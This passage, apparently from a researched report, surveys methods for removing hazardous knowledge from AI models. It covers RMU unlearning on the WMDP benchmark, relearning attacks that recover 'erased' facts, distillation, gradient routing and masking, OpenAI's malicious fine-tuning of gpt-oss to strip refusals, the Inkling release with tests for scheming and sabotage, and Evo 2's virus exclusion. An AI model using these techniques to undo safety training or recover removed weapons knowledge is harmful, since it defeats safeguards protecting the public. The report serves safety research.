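Roland and colleagues did include cybersecurity among their four subjects, and removing it worked about as well as removing the others. But their cybersecurity data were research papers, and they measured how well the model predicted the text of such papers. A model could predict that text badly and still be good at finding flaws in code. None of these experiments tested whether a filtered model could break into computer systems.

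Filtering might work better against exploit writing, which models learn less directly from ordinary programming. For example, a filter could have removed the published walkthroughs that Mythos Preview sometimes drew on. But an agent with web access could still look them up, and a capable enough model might reinvent the techniques. Anthropic acknowledges that some dual-use abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

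## Erasing knowledge from a trained model: the WMDP benchmark and its successors

Developers have to filter data before training, but they often learn what a model knows only afterwards. Retraining a large model without the dangerous documents can cost as much as the original training. Unlearning methods try to avoid this cost by removing the knowledge from the finished model.

In the best-known attempt, *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, March 2024) introduced a test of hazardous knowledge and a method, RMU, for erasing it. Judged by that test, RMU worked very well, but later that year other researchers showed that most of the knowledge was still in the weights.

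### A public test of hazardous knowledge

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. When WMDP was released, companies were already testing models for dangerous knowledge in these fields, but they did so privately, so outside researchers could not tell whether a method for reducing that knowledge worked. FAR.AI's safety-gap study and Deep Ignorance both used the benchmark.

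Because publishing dangerous questions would have helped attackers, experts wrote WMDP's questions about related knowledge, such as what someone would have to learn first. They also withheld 122 biology questions that they judged too sensitive, and used them to check the public ones. One model, Zephyr-7B, scored about the same on both sets, before and after unlearning.

Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed for misuse, while one with a high score may still be unable to put its knowledge together. The inference from a low score is reasonable for an ordinary model, but much less reliable for one deliberately trained to score badly.

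### How RMU works

RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, fine-tunes a model so that its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, become useless when the text is hazardous. It reduces the sum of two losses:

forget loss = average of ‖*M*(*t*) − *c*·*u*‖² over the tokens *t* of hazardous text

retain loss = average of ‖*M*(*t*) − *M*₀(*t*)‖² over the tokens *t* of harmless text

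total loss = forget loss + *α* × retain loss

Here *M*(*t*) stands for the activations at one chosen layer of the model being changed, and *M*₀(*t*) for those of the original model. The forget loss pushes the activations on hazardous text towards *u*, a random direction that stays fixed throughout training, and the constant *c* sets how far to push them. The retain loss keeps the activations on harmless text close to the original model's, and *α* sets how much weight this loss gets.

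An earlier version of RMU pushed activations towards a direction meant to represent a novice's understanding. Li and colleagues then found that the direction hardly mattered, and that the method worked by making the activations too large for later layers to process. RMU also adjusts the weights of only three layers, so it corrupts the activations partway through the network but leaves intact whatever the other layers had stored about the subject.

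For the hazardous text, the researchers used passages about hacking from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the papers used to write the biology questions. The harmless text came from Wikipedia. They had also collected ordinary biology and computing texts, but RMU worked better with material that was unlike the hazardous text and so less likely to reteach the erased knowledge. They did not try to erase chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability.

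| Model | Biology, before and after | Cybersecurity, before and after | General knowledge (MMLU), before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 64% → 31% | 44% → 28% | 58% → 57% |
| Yi-34B | 75% → 31% | 50% → 29% | 73% → 71% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 75% → 34% | 52% → 31% | 68% → 67% |

Guessing gives 25% on all three tests, so RMU removed most of each model's measurable advantage over guessing in the two hazardous subjects, while lowering its general-knowledge score by one or two points. Three older unlearning methods did much worse on Zephyr-7B, leaving its biology score between 44% and 60% and lowering its general-knowledge score by 7 to 17 points.

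The overall MMLU score averages 57 subjects, so it obscures large losses in some of them. On the introductory virology questions, Zephyr-7B's score fell from 52% to 26% and Yi-34B's from 57% to 22%. On computer security, Yi-34B's score fell from 84% to 46%. College biology scores fell by only 5 points in both models.

### Was the knowledge gone?

Li and colleagues trained probes to extract the right answers from the unlearned models' activations, but the probes did only slightly better than guessing. They also ran an automated attack on Yi-34B. It got the original model to answer two hazardous questions in under 50 steps, but the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps.

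But when Li and colleagues fine-tuned an unlearned model on the hacking texts, its cybersecurity score recovered. They concluded that RMU does not reduce the risk from open-weight models. They were mainly concerned with hosted models, whose developers could apply unlearning after a customer fine-tuned a model and before the customer used it.

A recovered score is hard to interpret, though. The tester has just given the model the material it was supposed to have forgotten, so the model may have relearned the subject. Working out the removal ratio would help, but that requires a model that never knew the subject, which most testers don't have.

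Deeb and Roger (2024) found a way around this problem in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* One of their data sets consists of 20th-century events and the years they happened. They made a model unlearn all the years, then retrained it on about 630 of them and asked it about 157 others. The retraining could not have taught the model those 157 answers, because knowing when one treaty was signed does not tell anyone when an unrelated election took place. If the model now got them right, they must have been in the weights all along, and the unlearning had only kept the model from giving them.

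The design follows from a strict definition of removal. If *Y* is the answer to a question and *U*(*θ*) stands for the weights after unlearning, the fact has gone only if

*I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0

where *I* is the mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about the other. In other words, the weights would look the same if the answer had been different. Deeb and Roger's example is the World Health Organization, founded in 1948. After perfect unlearning, nobody could tell from the weights whether the training data had said 1948 or 1949.

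They tested RMU and two other methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B. One of the others trains the model to give the forgotten text a low probability, and the third trains it on wrong answers. Besides the years, they used exam subjects with little overlap and a version of WMDP without questions that shared information. They measured

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

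with both accuracies taken on the facts left out of the retraining. The rate was at least 88% for every method and all three data sets, as long as the unlearning had not cost the model more than 5% of its accuracy on other material. The retraining was cheap, at most six passes through the 630 or so questions.

The 88% recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge came back, because a model that knew nothing would still get a quarter of the questions right. If the original model scored 70%, for example, 88% recovery would mean a score of about 62%, which is still 81% of the original's margin over guessing. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. Even when RMU was set so high that accuracy on the knowledge the model was meant to keep fell to 25%, most of the forgotten years came back.

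Deeb and Roger invented people with random birthdays to check that retraining a model on some facts taught it nothing about the others. A model that had never seen any of the birthdays, retrained on some, reached at most 31% accuracy on the rest. They then fine-tuned a model on all the birthdays and made it unlearn them. The recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three unlearning methods, but still high for RMU. Facts learned in a short fine-tuning run therefore seem easier to erase than facts from pre-training. Some researchers test unlearning on invented facts, which may make their methods look better than they are.

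Like other relearning tests, this one cannot prove that knowledge is gone. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not bring back the others. The test also works only for facts that are independent of one another. A skill such as programming is hard to divide into independent parts, so the test could not show whether a model had lost its ability to hack.

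Later work has mostly confirmed the result. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes a retest of models that had unlearned WMDP material, which concluded that unlearning is about as easy to undo as ordinary safety training. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) cites several studies in which unlearned models produced supposedly forgotten information without any retraining. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks can also restore the knowledge, much as O'Brien and colleagues found with circuit breaking.

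One explanation is that common unlearning methods leave the weights where a small change in almost any direction restores the old behaviour. Some researchers have therefore trained models so that the unlearning lasts even when the weights are disturbed. This helps against light retraining, but longer retraining restores the knowledge. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) still describes hazardous knowledge as often recoverable after unlearning.

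### Training a new model to imitate the unlearned one

Perhaps these methods fail because they imitate forgetting badly. An experiment in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* suggests that even perfect imitation would not be enough.

The researchers trained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a second one on the English text alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions in both languages until the two models' predictions were almost identical. The bilingual model then appeared to have forgotten Korean. But when the researchers retrained both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only model, because its weights still contained most of what it needed.

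They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to copy the same predictions. It behaved like the other two, but it relearned Korean about as slowly as the model that had never seen any.

Distillation means training one model (the student) to reproduce the predictions of another (the teacher). A student that starts from random weights can learn only what the teacher's predictions reveal. If the teacher has been trained to give uninformative predictions about a subject, the student can learn little about that subject from them, even if the teacher's weights still contain the knowledge.

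A developer could therefore apply an ordinary unlearning method, which needs only a small sample of labelled hazardous text, and then distil the result into a new model. In the experiments, distilled models resisted relearning far better than models that had only gone through unlearning, and in some cases almost as well as models trained on perfectly filtered data. But the distilled models took as many training steps as the original model, so the developer in effect has to pre-train twice.

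A cheaper version, called UNDO, damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation. The damaged weights are

*θ*′ = (1 − *α*)*θ* + *αβN*

where *θ* stands for the unlearned weights, *N* is random noise and *β* sets the size of the noise. With *α* = 0, nothing changes. As *α* rises towards 1, less of the old model survives, so relearning gets harder and repair gets more expensive. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It used 60–80% as much computation, and the researchers had to label only 0.01% of the training data.

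Distillation also passes on the teacher's faults. In a second experiment, the researchers made a model unlearn multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. The best unlearning method cut the model's multiplication and division score from 87% to 1%, but also cut its addition and subtraction score from 88% to 80%. RMU left the addition and subtraction score at only 62%, and models distilled from that teacher also relearned multiplication and division more easily.

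The results were weaker on a real language model. The researchers applied UNDO to the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 and tested it on the biology and cybersecurity questions in WMDP. UNDO made it harder to retrain than unlearning alone did, but the model's MMLU score fell about 5 points from 55%. Other methods offered a similar balance between resistance to retraining and general knowledge. The researchers had used mild damage, with *α* = 0.25, because they could not repair heavier damage. At 0.35, the repaired model scored 37% on MMLU, and at 0.6 it scored 25%, the same as guessing.

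The researchers blame this result on too little training. They repaired Gemma with 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the 2 trillion it was originally trained on. Their small models had needed 20–35% of their original data to recover from damage of 0.6. If Gemma needed the same share, the repair would take 400 to 700 billion tokens, more than a thousand times as many as they used. A large developer could afford that, and the researchers expect that it would work, but they haven't shown that it does.

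Many developers already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. Unlearning the dangerous subject in the teacher first would add little to the cost of making these smaller models. The teacher would still have the knowledge even after unlearning, so the developer could release only the student.

### Keeping the knowledge in a part that can be deleted

Developers can also decide before training which part of a model will store what it learns about a dangerous subject, and then delete that part.

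A model learns by using the gradient, which indicates how each weight should change to improve the prediction. Normally every document can change every weight. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a way to block the gradient selectively. The method adds spare units to the network, trains it so that text on a chosen subject mainly changes the weights of those units, and removes the units at the end.

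The method has an advantage over filtering because it can work even when many dangerous documents have no label. In one experiment, the researchers took what a model learned from only the word "California" and confined it to one part of the network. What the model learned about related words, including "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", ended up there too. The researchers suggest that once the chosen units have learned something useful about a subject, those units also help predict unlabelled text about it, so the rest of the network has fewer errors to correct and learns less about it. They call this absorption.

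Their first test used a tiny model, with 28 million parameters, trained on children's stories. The researchers tried to remove its knowledge of stories that mentioned forests or trees. Gradient routing removed more than filtering did when some of these stories had no label, but filtering resisted retraining better when all of them had labels. Gradient routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage increased with the amount of text routed.

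They then tried to remove virology from a model with 700 million parameters by routing 20 words related to the subject to chosen units and deleting those units. The deletion badly damaged the whole model, so they briefly retrained it on general text and then on two hazardous documents. Its loss ended 0.18 higher than before the deletion on hazardous biology text and 0.03 higher on general text. This means the probability it gave to the correct next token was on average about 17% lower in hazardous text and 3% lower in general text.

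A critic questioned the retraining test, and the researchers agreed and reported a new one in the LessWrong discussion *Gradient routing: masking gradients to localize computation*. After retraining on the original mixture of text, the loss on hazardous biology was still about 0.1 higher, equivalent to a probability about 10% lower. The deletion had an effect, but a model only this much worse at predicting virology text clearly retains knowledge of virology.

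### Anthropic's selective gradient masking

Researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme published an improved version, selective gradient masking, in December 2025. *Beyond Data Filtering* explains how it divides the weights into a small dedicated part and the rest, and the training text into three groups:

- Text labelled as dangerous passes through the whole network, but only the dedicated weights change in response.
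- Text labelled as harmless passes through with the dedicated weights switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- Unlabelled text trains the whole network in the ordinary way.

At the end of training, the developer sets the dedicated weights to zero. The older method blocked the training signal at the units' activations, which also disturbed learning in earlier layers and let some of the knowledge leak into other weights. The new method lets the signal through and cancels only the unwanted weight changes.

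The researchers measured the remaining leakage by removing Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories. In one run, they left 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After the deletion, the model performed about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on fewer than a million Spanish tokens, so the leakage was equivalent to less than 1% of the unlabelled text. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all of it. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. If that trend continued, the method would tolerate labelling mistakes best in the largest models, where filtering mistakes may do the most harm.

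In a more realistic test, they trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They then retrained it on biology until it predicted biology text as well as a normally trained model, and did the same with models that had gone through RMU or filtering.

| Method | Biology text needed to relearn the subject |
|---|---|
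| RMU | 13 million tokens |
| Filter that removed only biology | 85 million |
| Filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

If the model trained with the stricter filter represents one that never learned biology, the removal ratio is about 0.14 for RMU and 1 for masking. The original training data contained roughly 137 million tokens of biology, so relearning took about two-thirds of that amount.

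Part of that resistance may have come from the model being slightly worse at everything. When the researchers compared it with filtered models that were equally weak in general, its relearning resembled that of the model with the narrower filter. That would lower the ratio slightly, to about 0.92.

With masking, a developer would need 5–6% more computation to reach the same general ability, but a single training run produces versions of the model with and without the dangerous knowledge, as with removable modules. The researchers expect that people could still supply the missing information in their requests, as with filtering. Their models were too small to get meaningful scores on WMDP, so the researchers measured only how well the models predicted text.

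### How far the results extend to large models

Distillation and masking both come close to removal in small models. Distillation has matched filtering only in models of at most a few hundred million parameters, and its advantage largely disappeared in the one test at 2 billion. The strongest evidence for masking comes from a model with 254 million parameters. Roland and colleagues' removable modules, which belong to the same family as masking, worked in models of up to 5 billion parameters, but against only a small amount of retraining. The largest Llama in the safety-gap study is about 80 times the size of a 5-billion-parameter model.

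Researchers have since used gradient routing on larger models to remove unintended behaviors rather than knowledge. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports experiments on models with 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in fine-tuning, which show that the technique can run at that scale. But a behavior learned late in training should be easier to remove than knowledge spread through a model by months of pre-training, much as Deeb and Roger's invented birthdays were easier to erase than real dates.

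Selective masking normally has to begin with pre-training, so developers cannot use it on a model they have already trained. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts it to finished mixture-of-experts models, a common type in which a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. Further training writes hazardous knowledge into designated experts, which the developer can delete. Meanwhile, the original experts train on general text without the designated ones, and their hazardous knowledge is supposed to decay. This would avoid a second pre-training run, but it depends on that decay being thorough. The parts of the model that process every token stay frozen throughout, so any hazardous knowledge stored there would survive the deletion.

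No released frontier model is publicly known to use distillation after unlearning, gradient routing or selective masking to remove dangerous knowledge.

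## gpt-oss: testing an open model as a malicious user might retrain it

Nobody has shown how to remove dangerous knowledge reliably from a large model, so a developer that wants to release open weights has to find out how dangerous other people could make them. OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025 as it prepared to release two text-only models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The larger has 117 billion parameters but runs on a single high-end chip.

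Developers of earlier open models had mostly estimated potential harm by measuring how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead retrained gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as they could make it. They call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

### How OpenAI played the attacker

The team imagined an attacker with machine learning expertise, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train an existing one much further.

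The team retrained gpt-oss to stop it refusing unsafe requests and to make it better at dangerous work. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero with no loss of general ability. Removing refusals resembles the safety-gap study of Llama and Qwen, but that study did not try to make the models better at dangerous work. For this, the team used OpenAI's reinforcement learning system to train one version on biology tasks with a web browser, and another on hacking puzzles with a browser and a coding terminal. They left out AI self-improvement, the third risk OpenAI tracks, because gpt-oss was far from the High threshold and a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

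OpenAI compared the results with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with its own closed model o3, which it had rated below High. For biology, it used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests, to approximate what an attacker might get by tricking a closed model.

### Biology: close to o3, short of the experts

The table combines the paper's comparisons with the expert scores in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI later used the last three tests on Astra.

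| Biology test | Expert score | Retrained gpt-oss against the experts | Against o3 | Against other open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below | About the same as all three |
| Hands-on knowledge | 80% | Below | One point above | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Mistakes in published procedures | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
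| Mistakes in unpublished procedures | 36% | Below | Below | Clearly above all three |

The released version scored zero on the questions that called for long written answers because it refused all of them. The retrained version scored higher than the experts on those questions, but the model still scored below the experts on questions about laboratory mistakes, even after training aimed at that skill.

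The paper's abstract says the retrained model underperforms o3, which is true of OpenAI's own tests taken together. On four further tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 on average. The two models are also very close on the test of hands-on knowledge, where *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts gpt-oss 1.2 points behind o3, not one point ahead. The paper used a slightly earlier copy of gpt-oss than the model card did, which may explain the difference.

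The retrained gpt-oss falling just below o3 is less reassuring if o3 was itself close to High. METR (2025), which reviewed the study's methods, notes that o3 had already beaten experts on three of OpenAI's four biology tests at the time, all except the test of published procedures. OpenAI's rating of o3 may therefore have depended heavily on that one test. Less than three weeks before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI had also begun treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed system that carries out tasks on a computer, as High in biology.

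### Hacking: little gained from retraining

The hacking version hardly improved. On professional-level puzzles, its gain was small enough to be due to chance, and it scored 3 points below o3. OpenAI also tested the models on five simulated networks, where an attacker has to carry out several steps in a row. No model completed any of them without help.

Wallace and colleagues explain the contrast with biology by noting that the gains there came mostly from removing refusals and using a browser. The original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and browsing gave it useful information only 4% of the time. Most of its failures had little to do with security. It misjudged how long commands would take, mishandled its tools, or gave up on a promising approach too early.

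The team also tried other ways to get more out of the model, but none added more than 4 percentage points. They estimate that the model would need about 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones. That many tries might be practical for someone searching open-source code on their own computer, but would probably deter an intruder who has to stay unnoticed on a live system.

If gpt-oss was limited by its general skill as an agent, an attacker would gain more by waiting for a better open model than by retraining this one. Later evidence from closed models is consistent with this, since Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking skill mainly to general improvements. The reassuring result for gpt-oss is therefore weak evidence about the next open model, even if nobody finds a better way to retrain.

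### What the data filter did

OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's pre-training text for material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, reusing a filter built for GPT-4o. It also roughly halved the amount of text from several biology collections.

To see whether the filtering had worked, the team compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained on the full amount of biology text. They expected o4-mini to do better at biology when neither model refused to answer. It did not, and they concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins". Casper and colleagues cite this as a case of ineffective filtering, but add that model cards rarely give enough detail, such as how much text the filter removed, to compare filters.

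The comparison is a better test of halving the biology text than of filtering out the dangerous part. A model trained on half of a large biology collection still sees a lot of biology, whereas the Deep Ignorance filter aimed to remove every document on its subject. If o4-mini's training text also went through the GPT-4o filter, the comparison provides no evidence about that filter's effect.

Wallace and colleagues suggest a more hopeful reading, that an attacker might not gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology text, because halving the amount made so little difference. But they did not test this, and they list as a limitation that further pre-training on the filtered-out documents might have made the model more dangerous. The omission matters because O'Brien and colleagues did something close to this to their own filtered models for less than $100 of computing per run, and OpenAI's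 hypothetical attacker has a budget thousands of times larger.

### What the outside reviewers could change

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method before release. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as most urgent. In response, OpenAI added training data closer to the test of laboratory mistakes, ran a new test based on unpublished procedures, and reported refusals separately from failures caused by a lack of ability.

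OpenAI explained why it rejected the other three urgent recommendations. One reviewer wanted the published-procedures test dropped from the criteria for High because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because no other test gave the same safety signal. It declined to rerun every test with a more elaborate set-up because it expected little gain. It also declined to measure how far open models could fill in where closed ones refuse, because closed models rarely refused its test questions, which were mostly harmless.

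METR's main remaining complaint concerns the threshold for rating a model High. It asked which scores would meet that threshold, and OpenAI replied that it decides by a "holistic process" that also considers threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the point again, OpenAI said it had set internal biology and chemistry thresholds in advance, but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore see that the retrained model scored below o3 on most tests, but cannot check how far it was from the High threshold.

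The review was deliberately narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 working days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its published account. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but it removed one passage comparing the paper with an earlier draft.

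### The case for release, and its weak points

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High even after the retraining. The company also argued that the release would add little risk, because attackers could already download models that were nearly as capable. Wallace and colleagues write that they gave this comparison more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases because the company can do little about an open model once it is released.

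The relative argument makes sense for a single release. If OpenAI had kept gpt-oss private, someone looking for help with biology could have used Kimi K2 instead, which scored nearly as well on most of the tests. The comparison probably even overstated how much gpt-oss added, because OpenAI retrained only its own model. The other three would probably have scored higher if they had been retrained the same way.

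The argument works much less well for a series of releases. Suppose 54% on some test marks a dangerous level of ability, the best open model scores 30%, and each new model beats the last by 3 points. Every developer can truthfully say that its model adds little, yet the eighth release reaches 54%. Something like this happened on a small scale during OpenAI's study. SecureBio found that the retrained gpt-oss scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, the strongest open model at the time. The later releases of Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 made gpt-oss easier to justify, and OpenAI cited them as confirmation that it did not significantly advance the state of the art.

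Wallace and colleagues anticipated this and advise developers to consider absolute as well as added risk, because a series of releases could otherwise bring open models to High or Critical without any obvious jump. However, the abstract of the paper's 2026 conference version sums up the case in relative terms, as a belief that the "net new harm" from releasing gpt-oss is limited.

Test scores also don't fully measure what a release adds. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, the largest open models need so much computing power and expertise that mainly well-resourced attackers can retrain them. A model that matches them but fits on one chip would give more people the same ability. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they considered only scores, not how easy each model is to run or retrain.

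Outsiders may also get more out of the weights than OpenAI did. OpenAI used a fairly small set of training tasks and simple tools, and says that better ones might have raised the scores. METR notes that the threat model left out better-resourced groups, such as a biology start-up that, with no harmful intent, retrains the model heavily for its own research and then publishes the result. People can also combine models or edit their weights directly, and Casper and colleagues report that researchers have studied these routes much less than fine-tuning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says it is still unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

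OpenAI answers that it used its best internal methods, which few attackers could match, on a model that had less to gain from further training because it had already had extensive reinforcement learning. This is good reason to think the estimate was sound in August 2025, but weaker reason to rely on it years later, because training methods will improve and the weights will still be available.

The relative argument also depends on existing open models being safe enough, which the comparison does not establish. OpenAI's absolute claim filled this gap in 2025, but developers may soon be unable to make such a claim. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* cites estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. If that held for biology, open models would have reached the level of ChatGPT Agent between January and July 2026. Wallace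 and colleagues expected something similar, and wrote that continuing to release models safely would probably require new methods, such as ways to stop users training a model for certain tasks, along with better defences across society.

### Inkling: the same argument a year later

Thinking Machines, an AI company led by the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, released the open-weight model Inkling on 15 July 2026. Inkling handles text, images and audio, and Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* gives its size as about a trillion parameters. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the last phase of Inkling's training used data generated by other open models, including Kimi K2.5.

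Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes three kinds of tests on Inkling and a smaller version. The company's own tests covered weapons, hacking, general misuse, and harmful prompts in 17 languages. Four outside organisations also had early access:

- Scale AI looked for general misuse.
- Handshake AI tested how the model treats vulnerable users, including children and people at risk of suicide.
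- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could tell it was being tested.

Finally, the company retrained both models to comply with harmful requests and tested them again on weapons and hacking. The retrained versions were still comparable to existing open models, and the company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

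The outside testing covered more kinds of harm than OpenAI's, but the retraining seems to have been less extensive. Thinking Machines calls the testing a study of worst-case capabilities, but describes training the models only to comply, with no added practice in biology or hacking. OpenAI's results suggest that training only for compliance would miss some of the danger in biology, where training with a browser also helped, but little of the danger in hacking. Thinking Machines gives no scores, so readers cannot judge how close the comparisons were.

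A more important difference is that Thinking Machines' conclusion is entirely relative. It says that Inkling is no worse than what people can already download, and that defenders already have to cope with models at least as strong. OpenAI said that its retrained model was below a defined level of danger, though it kept the exact threshold private. Thinking Machines recognises part of the problem, calling the finding that a model does not advance the dangerous frontier "important but not sufficient". It says it also considered whether Inkling's ease of customisation or its handling of images and audio would make harmful abilities easier to use.

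For stronger models, Thinking Machines proposes to widen access in stages, from a monitored API to supervised fine-tuning and then to open weights, if the evidence supports it. It could still withdraw the model at any stage before the weights are released. Inkling's weights and the fine-tuning service became available on the same day, so the model did not go through these stages in public. The company has not yet published the conditions under which it would stop widening access.

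It also aims to avoid the choice between releasing a dangerous model and withholding a useful one. It disputes the common assumption that dangerous abilities emerge with general intelligence whether or not anyone trains for them. It cites Deep Ignorance and Anthropic's filtering trial as early evidence that a developer can keep dangerous biology knowledge out of a model with little loss of other abilities. But it calls this "an open research question", since a capable model might work out the missing knowledge.

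### How many developers run such tests?

By late 2025, few developers had reported testing their open models after retraining them as a malicious user might. Casper and colleagues looked at organisations that had released a language model in 2025, picked the ten whose models were downloaded most from Hugging Face, and read the technical report for each one's most popular model. The ten included Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Z.ai. Only OpenAI's report described such a test. Six of the ten reports mentioned choosing training data for safety, some in only a sentence or two, and none mentioned training the model to resist tampering or releasing it in stages.

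Some companies may have run tests that they did not report, and Casper and colleagues caution against taking the lack of a report as proof that no test was run. But an unpublished test doesn't help anyone else decide whether a release was safe, or help the next developer run a better test.

Inkling shows that the practice had spread at least a little by 2026. Z.ai's 2025 report mentioned no such test, but the company has since co-written the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026, which calls for this kind of test before every frontier release. The framework also recommends that developers of open models act at lower levels of model ability than developers of closed models, but notes that nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specifically for open weights.

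## Evo 2: leaving out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants

Many AI models used in chemistry and biology take in a molecule or a stretch of DNA and produce a score or a new sequence. Like chatbots, these models can have dangerous uses that their developers did not intend.

An early warning came from *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022). The researchers used a model that proposed new molecules and normally marked them down for predicted toxicity. They reversed this goal, and in under six hours the model proposed about 40,000 molecules it predicted to be toxic. These included known chemical weapons and new molecules predicted to be even more toxic, according to the review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*. The researchers made none of them, so nobody knows how many of the predictions were right.

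A model that helps chemists avoid poisons has to predict which compounds are poisonous, and someone looking for poisons can use the same predictions. If the developers had removed that ability, the model would have proposed drugs without accounting for whether they might poison the patient.

Developers of genome models have an easier choice in one respect, because they can leave a whole group of organisms out of the training data and still have a useful model. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, did this with Evo 2, which it released in February 2025.

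### What a genome model learns

A genome is a long string written in four chemical letters, A, C, G and T. Evo 2 learned to predict the next letter, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained the largest version, with 40 billion parameters, on 9.3 trillion letters from organisms of every major kind (*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*). It can take up to a million letters into account at once.

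Nobody told the model what any of the letters do. But organisms with badly damaged genes tend not to survive, so harmful mutations are rare in the genomes that biologists collect, and the model gives them a low probability. Researchers can therefore score a mutation as

effect score = log *p*(mutated sequence) − log *p*(natural sequence)

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the sequence. A strongly negative score suggests that the mutation does damage. Evo 2 could often pick out harmful variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, without any training on that task.

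The model can also write DNA. Brixi and colleagues had it generate a genome resembling that of a very simple bacterium, and nearly 70% of the genes contained parts that matched known protein families, compared with 18% of the genes its predecessor wrote.

The team published Evo 2's weights, code and training data. Training took about 2.25 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly 2% of the threshold in California's law on frontier models. A specialised model can therefore be among the most capable in its field and still fall outside rules written for large language models.

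### What the makers left out

Brixi and colleagues excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans, other animals, plants and fungi) from Evo 2's training data, but kept viruses that infect only bacteria. They wanted to avoid giving everyone who downloaded the model the ability to design viruses that cause human disease. "We just wanted to be extra careful," Brian Hie, one of the senior researchers, told The New York Times (2026).

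Data exclusion has become the usual safeguard for open biological models. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, also left out viral sequences, along with sequences from an official list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. One reason may be that other safeguards are poorly suited to these models. A model that only continues DNA sequences doesn't converse with users, so it can't refuse their requests that way, and users of an open model can switch off any filter around it.

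Brixi and colleagues checked the effect of the exclusion in three ways. Evo 2 was poor at predicting the letters in the genomes of the excluded viruses. Its scores for mutations in the proteins of human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements of the mutations' effects. When the team tried to get it to write proteins from human viruses, the results were effectively random.

All three checks tested the model as released. None used a retrained version like the one OpenAI later built to estimate the worst case for gpt-oss. Brixi and colleagues warned that further training might undo the exclusion.

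The exclusion also gives up possible medical benefits. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* that a model that understood human viruses could help with vaccine design and gene therapy, which often uses modified viruses to carry genes into a patient's cells.

### Adding the viruses back

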